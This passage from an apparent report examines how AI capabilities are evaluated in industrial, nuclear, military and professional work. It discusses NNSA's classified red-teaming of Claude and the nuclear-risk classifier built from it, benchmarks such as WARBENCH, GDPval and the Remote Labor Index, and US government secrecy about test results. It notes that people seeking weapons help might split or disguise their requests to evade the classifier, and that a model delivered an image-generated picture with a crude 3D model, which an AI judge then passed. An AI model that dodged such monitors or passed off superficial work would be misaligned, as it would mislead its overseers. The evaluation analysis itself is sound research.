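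Dragos is more cautious and concludes that current models provide no novel capabilities specific to industrial systems. It sees the danger in models speeding up attacks and making OT visible to intruders who would otherwise have overlooked it. Its account draws on real investigations of what attackers had been doing with AI, but as evidence of what the models could do, it has the same weakness as AISI's first result. The attempt ended at the gateway, so the case does not show how Claude would have behaved beyond it. Later models moved equipment in Booz Allen's laboratory.

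Dragos advises operators not to rely on prevention alone and to monitor their control networks more closely. It sells products for this monitoring, but the advice is sensible regardless.

### Knowing what not to touch

Security professionals need process knowledge to avoid the disruption that attackers want to cause. A company may hire them to look for weaknesses in a working plant, where a careless check could stop production. Sabin notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack might disrupt them. An attacker who knows nothing about refrigeration could therefore still break something by accident, which is one more reason not to treat the need for engineering knowledge as a reliable barrier.

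At Stanford, Ho built a small benchmark for this problem, described in *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*. Four models searched for weaknesses in a web application and in a simulated water treatment system. Ho scored them on what they found and on whether they kept the system available and managed the risks of their own actions. Avoiding disruption to a plant takes some of the same knowledge as causing it, so a score for restraint is indirect evidence of process knowledge, as are the benchmarks of running a plant well. The evidence is imperfect because a model can also keep a plant running by doing very little.

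Companies have probably learned more than they have published. Dragos' *Frontier AI in OT Defense*, an announcement for a talk by the company's chief executive, Robert M. Lee, mentions "non-public work with frontier AI labs". The people who know best how plants fail may already have tested the models on that knowledge, under agreements that keep the questions and scores private.

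## Nuclear weapons: testing inside a classified environment

Testing AI models on nuclear weapons requires more than a private agreement, because many of the answers an evaluator would need are classified. OpenAI tested its models on unclassified questions, published the scores, and acknowledged that it could not assess some steps in weapons development. Anthropic let staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), who have access to classified answers, test its models in a Top Secret environment. Anthropic later published figures for a filter that resulted from this work, but not what the testers learned about the models.

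### OpenAI's unclassified questions

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report for its o1 model, describes three tests of whether the model could help people create nuclear weapons or radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. For the first test, OpenAI recruited nine specialists with experience in industry or government. They held 42 conversations with a version of o1 that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests and rated the risk in each. The final ratings were Low for 32 conversations and Medium for ten.

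Specialists had at first rated four of the conversations High, but colleagues who reviewed them lowered the ratings. OpenAI required this review only for ratings of High or above. The review could therefore correct a specialist who overestimated the danger, but not one who missed it.

Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the other two tests, both multiple-choice. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on topics relevant to the spread of nuclear weapons, and o1 beat an earlier model, GPT-4o, by 20%. The other had 87 harder questions, which required expert or tacit knowledge, links between fields, and calculation. Most of its topics concern radioactive sources or the sabotage of facilities, not nuclear explosives. The released version of o1 scored 70% on this harder set.

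OpenAI compares these scores only with those of its other models and gives no expert baseline for the nuclear questions. The same report does give one for a similar set of biology questions, on which o1 beat the median expert score of 57% but not the expert consensus score of 80%.

OpenAI used no classified information or Restricted Data, the legal category that covers American nuclear weapons secrets. It wrote that this restricted its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the US Department of Energy, which includes NNSA. It believed that the released version of o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but added that this assessment was "limited by what we can test".

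OpenAI's conclusion also depends partly on refusals. The released model refused every prompt that had led to a Medium or High rating, and OpenAI rated it Low. About a quarter of the conversations with the unrestricted version reached Medium, which is better evidence of capability.

In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the published data did not come from the model OpenAI released, and that OpenAI had elicited the model's capabilities poorly. If he is right, the nuclear scores may understate o1's knowledge even of unclassified material.

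OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card*, published in February 2025, repeated the warning about classified information almost word for word. Deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, scored 74% on the 87 harder questions, but a gain of four percentage points is only three or four questions and could easily be chance. OpenAI added that nuclear material and the equipment to produce it are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to conceal. These barriers are a good reason to expect less harm from a knowledgeable model, but they are not evidence about how much the model knows.

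Two months later, OpenAI gave nuclear threats a lower priority in its testing. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to measuring certain "Tracked Categories" of capability whenever it releases a model the framework covers. To qualify, a category must meet five criteria, one of which is that evaluators can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. OpenAI placed nuclear and radiological capabilities among its "Research Categories", which do not meet all five. The framework does not specify which criteria they fail, but it says that OpenAI's response to such a capability would have to account for the complexity of handling classified information.

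The effect was visible by July 2025, when OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* reported capability tests in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but none in nuclear weapons. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy new laws, lists nuclear threats among the risks the company assesses. Listing a risk doesn't establish that anyone has tested for it, or that a test used better information than the one in 2024.

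### Government testers and a private model

Anthropic's work with NNSA began in April 2024. In November 2024, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that NNSA had started with Claude 3 Sonnet and was moving to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme due to end in February 2025. The testers were "red teaming" the models, or deliberately trying to make them fail, in this case by getting them to reveal information that could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment.

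Testing the model inside a classified environment solves a problem that OpenAI could not, because cleared testers can ask about classified subjects, recognise correct answers, and record them without telling anyone outside. The questions can also stay inside, which matters because a precise question may reveal what weapons designers consider important.

The difficulty is getting useful information out of the classified environment. In August 2025, Anthropic described how it and NNSA had done this after a year of testing. NNSA used what it had learned to draw up a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about developing nuclear weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic.

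Anthropic's staff then turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones. To check it, they needed examples of both kinds. NNSA could not release classified material, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.

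Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process. The exchange relied on people deciding what they could share, rather than on technical methods that let two parties use each other's data without seeing it.

The arrangement let government specialists correct a private company's work without explaining all their reasons. But if a warning sign was too secret to include in the list, the classifier may not recognise it. The artificial prompts might not expose the gap, because they too came from examples that NNSA could share. NNSA's staff could have noticed such a gap and steered Anthropic towards closing it, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

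### What 96% accuracy means

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic's announcement leads with this figure, rounded to 96%, but it depends heavily on the mix of prompts in the test.

The mix can be worked out from the published figures. If s is the share of prompts that were concerning, the classifier was right about 94.8% of that share and all of the rest, so

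0.948s + (1 − s) = 0.962

s = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the test prompts were therefore concerning. In a set of 300, that would be about 220 concerning prompts and 80 harmless ones. A classifier that flagged everything would have been 73% accurate.

Real conversations are very different from the test prompts. Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare, and most people who ask about nuclear physics are presumably not trying to build a bomb. When concerning conversations are rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on how the classifier treats harmless ones, which were the smaller part of the test. The classifier raised no false alarms on about 80 harmless prompts, which is encouraging, but at the 95% confidence level the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

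Suppose the true rate is 1% and ten of every 10,000 conversations about nuclear subjects are concerning. Both numbers are invented because Anthropic has not published the real ones.

| | Anthropic's test, if it had 300 prompts | Invented example, 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Concerning | about 220 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 80 | 9,990 |
| Concerning and flagged | about 208 | 9 or 10 |
| Harmless but flagged | 0 | about 100 |
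| Overall accuracy | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 100% | about 9% |

In the invented example, accuracy rises to 99% even though about eleven of every twelve flags are wrong. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate while missing every dangerous conversation. The 96.2% figure is therefore a poor guide to how the classifier performs in use. The detection rate is more informative because it isn't affected by the share of conversations that are concerning, but it applies to real use only if real concerning conversations resemble the artificial ones.

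The artificial prompts may not fully resemble real ones. Someone seeking help with a weapon has reason to disguise the request or spread it over many innocent-looking questions. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* also reports that Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train and to test the classifier. If any of the same prompts were used for both, the test was easier than classifying prompts from strangers would be.

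Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic, where it caught prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who were running routine tests. Because the red teamers didn't know about the classifier, this was a fairer test of detection than the artificial prompts. But Anthropic does not report how many prompts they tried or how many the classifier missed.

The classifier also raised false alarms when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, flagging some conversations that were only about the news. A further step, in which Anthropic's system reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic judges that the classifier performed well on real traffic, which was more complex than its test data, but gives no rates that would let others confirm this.

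All these numbers describe the classifier's performance and do not measure Claude's capability, because the classifier could catch every question about nuclear weapons whether Claude could answer all of them or none. The red teaming was relevant to capability, but Axios reported in 2024 that Anthropic had not disclosed the findings because they were sensitive. Anthropic's 2025 account does not include them either.

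Anthropic's later actions are poor evidence of what the government testers found. The company might have built a filter because they had found something alarming, or as a precaution even if they had found nothing. Its continued release of new models is weak evidence that NNSA found no immediate danger, or that both organisations thought safeguards would be enough.

### Can a model reveal secrets it never saw?

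Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, has a background in nuclear safety and considers the project security theatre. In comments to WIRED, given on the institute's website in *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, and that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

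Her reasoning also undermines any claim that the red teaming was thorough. Suppose NNSA's staff asked hundreds of questions and Claude revealed nothing dangerous. A model without the relevant knowledge would pass whether the questions were searching or badly chosen, so the result would be weak evidence that the same questions could expose a model that had the knowledge. Laboratories deal with this problem by trying a test on a sample known to contain what they are looking for. Anthropic mentions no equivalent check in its account.

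Khlaaf's premise is probably correct for the versions of Claude in these tests, because a private company has no lawful way to collect classified documents as training data. It is less clear whether a model needs them. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic and OpenAI helped found, held workshops with nuclear security experts. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports the experts' concern that AI could gather scattered public information about a nuclear facility and make "novel inferences" from it. The workshops dealt with theft and sabotage at civilian sites, not weapons design, and the Forum calls its findings preliminary.

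The first nuclear weapons designers had no secret documents to learn from, which gives some support for extending the argument. But they had thousands of colleagues and could run experiments, so their success doesn't show that a model could get as far by reasoning from published sources.

If a model worked out something secret, an evaluator without a clearance might not recognise it. This is the best reason for classified testing, even when the model has had access only to public data. Cleared testers can compare its answers with facts that OpenAI's multiple-choice questions had to avoid, and so tell a plausible mistake from a correct deduction.

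The classifier can be useful even when the model knows nothing secret. It is meant to detect people who seem to be developing a weapon, and a company might want to stop them even if the model's answers were useless to them. Unclassified information can also help a beginner. Khlaaf's objection is therefore strong against treating red-teaming that finds no problems as proof that the tests were good, but weaker against running the tests or using the classifier.

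Khlaaf's premise may not hold for every future system. ExecutiveGov, a government contracting news site, reports that NNSA asked companies for information about developing AI for classified use and preparing data to train it, with replies due in January 2026. One aim was to streamline nuclear weapons development. A model trained on classified data would have the knowledge that Khlaaf says Claude lacks, though it would presumably stay on government networks, where the public could not question it.

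### Testing since the Anthropic project

The US government had intended to make such testing routine. In October 2024, the White House's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States’ Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* gave the Energy Department 120 days to seek the ability to test AI models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks, mainly through NNSA. The plan covered classified and unclassified tests, and included automated evaluations, a way for people to question models directly, and technical and legal arrangements for transferring models securely. It explicitly included Restricted Data, which OpenAI could not use. The deadline fell in February 2025, a month after President Trump replaced President Biden.

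Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that it was still working with NNSA on evaluations. In February 2026, a dispute over military use of Claude led Trump to order federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. Claude was by then available throughout Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (Axios, *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*, 2026). An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026) that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. It was unclear from the statement whether the nuclear tests would continue.

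The order did not end all cooperation on classified systems. In June, the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) described recent joint work on computer security, which is separate from weapons knowledge. But the dispute exposed a weakness in classified testing. Only the government can provide the secrets and the cleared staff, so a political quarrel can interrupt the tests for reasons unrelated to the model's danger, and outsiders may not find out if this happens.

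Other developers have also agreed to government testing. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported in May that the three companies would submit models to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group the centre oversees, conducts the evaluations. The group can draw on nuclear expertise, since NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, lists the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories among the initial members. But according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, NIST said the tests would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That list does not include nuclear weapons, although NNSA could be testing for them separately without announcing it.

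Weapons scientists are also learning about the models by using them. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reports that Los Alamos runs OpenAI models on a classified supercomputer for research on the nuclear stockpile, including how plutonium ages. These scientists are well placed to judge how much the models understand, perhaps better than someone running a short test. But their work is not a published evaluation, and any judgement that relies on classified results would have to stay classified.

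The Frontier Model Forum proposes to avoid the secrecy problem by studying an earlier stage. It argues that the main obstacle to getting a nuclear weapon is obtaining the material, not the knowledge, so evaluators can focus on whether AI would help people steal material or sabotage a facility. It hopes to design tests for this that use no sensitive or classified information.

The argument about material is persuasive when applied to a small group, but less so for a government that can produce its own material. Tests of theft and sabotage would also be a proxy that doesn't measure knowledge of weapons design. Secrecy would limit these tests too, because much of what experts know about the weak points of nuclear sites is sensitive or classified. The Forum acknowledges that without realistic details, it can be hard to design effective evaluations or decide what score should count as dangerous.

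*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the nuclear test with the fullest public design, measures what language models recommend in policy scenarios. Of its 151 scenarios, 76 are about the escalation of a crisis, and arms control, proliferation and non-proliferation have 25 each. International relations experts could write these without access to weapons secrets. In the escalation scenarios, how often a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons depended on which country it was advising and, for some models, on how the question was framed. The benchmark doesn't test technical knowledge, so a model could recommend restraint in every scenario and still know a great deal about how to build a weapon.

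## Defence engineering: public benchmarks and withheld results

It is hard for outsiders to test how well AI systems can design, build and maintain conventional military equipment, such as aircraft, ships and radar. This work is less secret than designing nuclear weapons, but much of the knowledge is still classified, a trade secret or tacit. Public military benchmarks mostly test decisions in battle instead. The US government has access to both secret engineering knowledge and unreleased AI models, but its testing centre has stopped publishing its research.

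### Decisions in battle

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. In each one, a language model commands one side and writes a plan of action. The team drew on public databases of wars and legal cases, and cut long wars down to single engagements. They replaced the names of countries, places and weapon systems with generic descriptions, and discarded any scenario that a model seemed to have memorised.

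Each plan earns up to three points for choosing targets, three for allocating forces, two for timing and two for protecting friendly troops. Dividing the total by ten gives a decision-quality score between 0 and 1. A separate compliance score is the share of opportunities to break the laws of war that the model did not take.

| Model | Decision quality | Legal compliance | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|
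| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.84 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.79 | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.69 | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.22 | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.19 | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.17 | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Two other large models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-4-Maverick, scored close to Qwen3.5-397B. Li and colleagues compare the models only with one another, so a reader can't tell whether a trained officer would score above or below 0.84. They ran the tests in January and February 2026, and developers have released much stronger models since.

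The models made worse decisions when they had less information. Removing 40% of the information in a scenario lowered Claude's decision quality from 0.84 to 0.74, and removing 60% lowered it to 0.52. Contradictory reports reduced decision quality more than missing information did. Replacing 40% of the information with contradictory reports lowered Claude's score to 0.48, because models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the conflict.

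Three language models did the grading, using checklists written by specialists in military law. All three were also among the nine models under test, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, came first. Averaging the three graders' marks limits any bias towards their own answers but doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues compared the graders with human experts on 27 scenarios and found that they agreed in 85% to 93% of cases when the graders used the checklists, and in 67% to 78% when they didn't. But this comparison tested how well the graders spotted legal violations, so it is weak evidence that they could recognise a good plan.

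None of the marks depends on engineering, so a model can get full marks for allocating armoured vehicles without knowing how to build one or diagnose an overheating engine. Taking out the names of weapon systems protected sensitive information but also removed technical detail that an engineering question would need. Li and colleagues limit their claims to decision-making and legal compliance, "rather than full operational military competence".

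### Stand-ins for engineering

WARBENCH comes closest to engineering when it tests whether small models could run on equipment in the field. Real military hardware is often proprietary or classified, so Li and colleagues used a gaming laptop as a proxy. They also tried quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. At the usual 16-bit precision, the three small models averaged 27 to 31 seconds per decision, well over the five-second limit. At 4-bit precision they averaged 17 to 20 seconds, and Phi-3 Mini's decision quality fell from 0.22 to 0.12.

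These results are about AI as a component of military equipment. They can help someone decide whether to install such a model in a vehicle, but they don't measure whether the model could help design or repair the vehicle.

Civilian engineering tests are a more natural proxy for defence engineering ability, since military and civilian machines obey the same physics. One is IPC-Bench, a process-control test on which the best system scored 0.418 out of 1 for constraints. A warship's cooling plant has to balance heat and flow just as a factory's does, so a model that truly couldn't write the constraints for a textbook cooling system would probably fail on the ship's too. But even a model that could write them might not know how the ship's plant has to perform after battle damage, because navies have good reason to keep that secret and process-control textbooks may not cover it.

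Evaluators may also be testing the wrong kind of AI. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) criticises the assumption that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to build it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, singled out models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Gupta and Reddie argue that such thresholds give "misplaced reassurance" because much smaller, specialised systems can be useful in war.

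One of their examples is Ukraine's military, which uses modest hardware to run models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. Another is Zhousidun, a dataset from China for training software to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Software like this would fail any written exam on military engineering. The small language models tested in WARBENCH did badly at command, but this isn't evidence that a small model built for a single job would do that job badly.

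Gupta and Reddie's examples show that useful military systems can fall below a computing threshold. They don't show how common such systems are, or that large language models matter less. Gupta and Reddie want regulators to rely on regularly updated tests of what systems can do. Those tests would still need someone with access to realistic military tasks.

### What the US government tests

The government is better equipped to run such tests. By May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave the centre versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators were less likely to mistake a refusal for a lack of capability. The centre's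 agreements that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also support testing in classified environments.

Military engineering could fall within the remit of TRAINS, the group of government experts that the centre oversees. When NIST announced the group in 2024, it listed "conventional military capabilities" among the subjects for testing, and the group's first members included the Defense Department's AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA). But NIST's shorter 2026 list of subjects omits both conventional military capabilities and nuclear weapons. The government therefore has the experts and models needed to test AI on defence engineering, but these announcements don't show that it has done so.

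*US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the administration did not disclose the details of the new agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the centre's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order requires agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

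The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Developers and the government would choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service warned that the framework could miss risks if major developers stayed out, the criteria for covered models were too narrow, or the review was too short.

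For defence engineering, the order's main limitation is that its benchmark measures only hacking ability. A model could be poor at hacking but good at diagnosing a worn turbine. Agencies may test other skills under other arrangements, but the order doesn't require them to.

### The withheld framework

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried it out (cited in Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Senator Budd raised the reported pause in a letter to two White House officials, which his office published at the end of June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The pause was still in force in November, when ABC News reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). By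 then, officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026).

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to release it, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records, and then sued.

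The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October, in which officials withheld all 30 records they had found, totalling 60 pages. The records are the seven-page framework, 28 messages that identify the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model, and a draft executive order.

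The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the names of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists. It also cited a cybersecurity law and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments in the documents it reviewed.

Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, its legal basis, the trusted partners, and the terms for joining a related clearinghouse for software flaws. It did not ask for test results, so even if it wins completely in court, the records might show how the government decides which models to examine but not how well those models performed.

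### Whether to publish

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. As in NNSA's nuclear tests, the questions and answers can reveal secrets, and a developer who had seen them could train a model to pass. An adversary could learn from detailed results which model is worth stealing, or which weaknesses in American systems AI can already find.

Critics mainly object that outsiders can't check decisions with large consequences. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues that the order leaves the most important judgements to an intelligence agency with a culture of secrecy, which makes those judgements hard to contest. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents Protect Democracy's case that an administration with a record of pressuring companies shouldn't be trusted to choose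 in private which products they may release. Protect Democracy supports rigorous testing, so its dispute with the government is about disclosure.

The framework is voluntary, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that it works as compulsory licensing in practice. As evidence, it cites the government's withdrawal of public access to Anthropic's Fable and the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Customers who lost access to Fable could not judge whether the test results justified the withdrawal.

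The arguments for secrecy are much stronger for questions and answer keys than for summary results. Britain's AI Security Institute has published how often models completed its simulated attack on an industrial control system, and CAISI published reports until June. Officials could reply that models have since become more dangerous, which is a fair reason to publish less detail but a weaker reason to publish nothing.

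Britain's published results may not fill the gap. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders don't know whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose early access to American models.

If the government tests a new model on aircraft design, finds nothing alarming and publishes no results, the public sees what it would see if nobody had run the test. Officials' silence is therefore no evidence about the model in either direction. The centre's count of more than 40 evaluations is no evidence either, because it does not show what each one covered. A restriction on a model's release is a little more informative, since it suggests that officials were worried about the model. But the lack of a restriction could mean that the model passed, that nobody tested it on that subject, or that the government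 chose not to act.

A published list of the subjects tested, without questions or scores, would let outsiders tell whether a test had found nothing or had never been run. The list would reveal far less than the full results, but any gaps in it would still show adversaries which capabilities the government had not examined.

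## Factory and office work: tasks written by practitioners

AI evaluators most often work with industry by paying practitioners for tasks from their own jobs. Many practitioners are willing to sell these examples, even when a government withholds test results or a company withholds data. Two large benchmarks built this way, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, both show steep progress since late 2025, but they give very different estimates of how good the models are.

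### GDPval: office work, judged blind

GDPval is OpenAI's test of professional work, named after gross domestic product. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings, counting an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. This gave them 44 occupations with combined earnings of $3 trillion a year. The 60% threshold would tend to leave out machinists and plant operators.

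The people who wrote the tasks had worked in their occupations for at least four years, and 14 on average. They had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Their former employers include Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and the US Department of Defense, so some of them probably know things they could never put in a task.

Each task consists of a request, often with reference files such as spreadsheets or design drawings, and the finished work that the expert produced. A task would take a professional seven hours on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, each of which went through at least three human reviews.

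GDPval has no answer key, so someone from the same occupation as the task reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. One comparison takes over an hour. For the main results, each model attempted 220 tasks three times, and three people compared each attempt with the human expert's work. The graders could sometimes guess which company's model had produced the work, because OpenAI's models tended to use long dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

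In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with graders rating 47.6% of its work as good as the expert's or better. It did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Clients care about both, but if good formatting can make up for a wrong calculation, the score is a poor guide to work in which one wrong number ruins a batch of chemicals.

Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. Suppose that one piece of work in each pair really is better, and that each grader independently picks it with probability q. Two graders then agree with probability

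q<sup>2</sup> + (1 − q)<sup>2</sup>

which equals 0.71 when q is about 0.82. On this simple model, a single grader picks the wrong one nearly one time in five. That makes the verdict on any one task unreliable, but matters less for an average over 220 tasks.

Scores have since risen considerably. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives the share of wins and ties as 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These appear to be the latest win-and-tie figures OpenAI has published. Its *GPT-5.6*, from July 2026, reports a different measure, GDPval-AA, and the results in its *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, include no GDPval score at all.

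The testing company Artificial Analysis adapted GDPval-AA from OpenAI's tasks. It reports Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated D points above another should win a comparison with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>)

Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol's work should beat Astra's about 56% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the current ranking with 1,866 points. These ratings help people choose between models, but they do not show how often a professional would have done the job better, because they only compare models with one another.

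### The Remote Labor Index: whole projects from freelancers

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and Scale AI released the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) in October 2025. It contains 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. They include product designs, architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Each has the client's brief, the files the freelancer started with, and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

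Human evaluators compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the system's work is acceptable and at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5%, or about six projects.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but this is weak evidence that they could recognise acceptable work. Nearly every project failed, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The ability to recognise acceptable work matters more now that models produce a lot of it.

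The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for three newer models, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* adds four more.

| System | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% |
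| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

With about 240 projects, the margin of error on the top score is roughly six percentage points, so Fable 5.2's lead is too large to be due to chance. Scores probably rose over the year because of better elicitation as well as better models. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each system a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised the work before submission. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, three times that of the other two models. The 2.5% may therefore have understated what the models of 2025 could do.

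The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It calibrated the judge on older models until the judge's overall pass rate matched the humans', then used it on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. One of these projects shows how an AI judge could wrongly pass a project. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but had made it with an image generator, and its 3D model was crude. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right software. Human experts are scarce in secret fields, which gives evaluators more reason to use an AI judge there, but also makes it harder for them to notice if the judge has started passing too many projects.

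GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 6.3% of the freelance projects. GDPval's requests are precise and mostly call for documents, slides and spreadsheets, while the freelance projects include far more design, video and 3D work. The grading differs too, because GDPval graders only compare one piece of work with another, while evaluators of the freelance projects judge whether a client would accept the work. Practitioners supplied the tasks for both benchmarks, so taking tasks from real work does not make a score a measure of professional work in general. Neither score would be a safe estimate for an untested job, such as finding a fault in a chemical plant.

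The length of a job does not help much with such estimates either. In some fields, such as programming, AI systems fail more often at tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety looked for this pattern in the freelance projects and did not find it. Models took minutes to finish some work that would take a person hours, yet failed to transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

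### A brass part

Both benchmarks leave out physical work. *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (Karvonen, 2025) tested how well language models could plan some. Karvonen, an AI researcher who has also machined prototype parts for rocket engines, asked models for a detailed plan to make a small brass part on a computer-controlled lathe and mill. A lathe spins the metal against a cutting tool, and a mill cuts with a spinning tool. He considers the job routine for a machinist in a prototype workshop.

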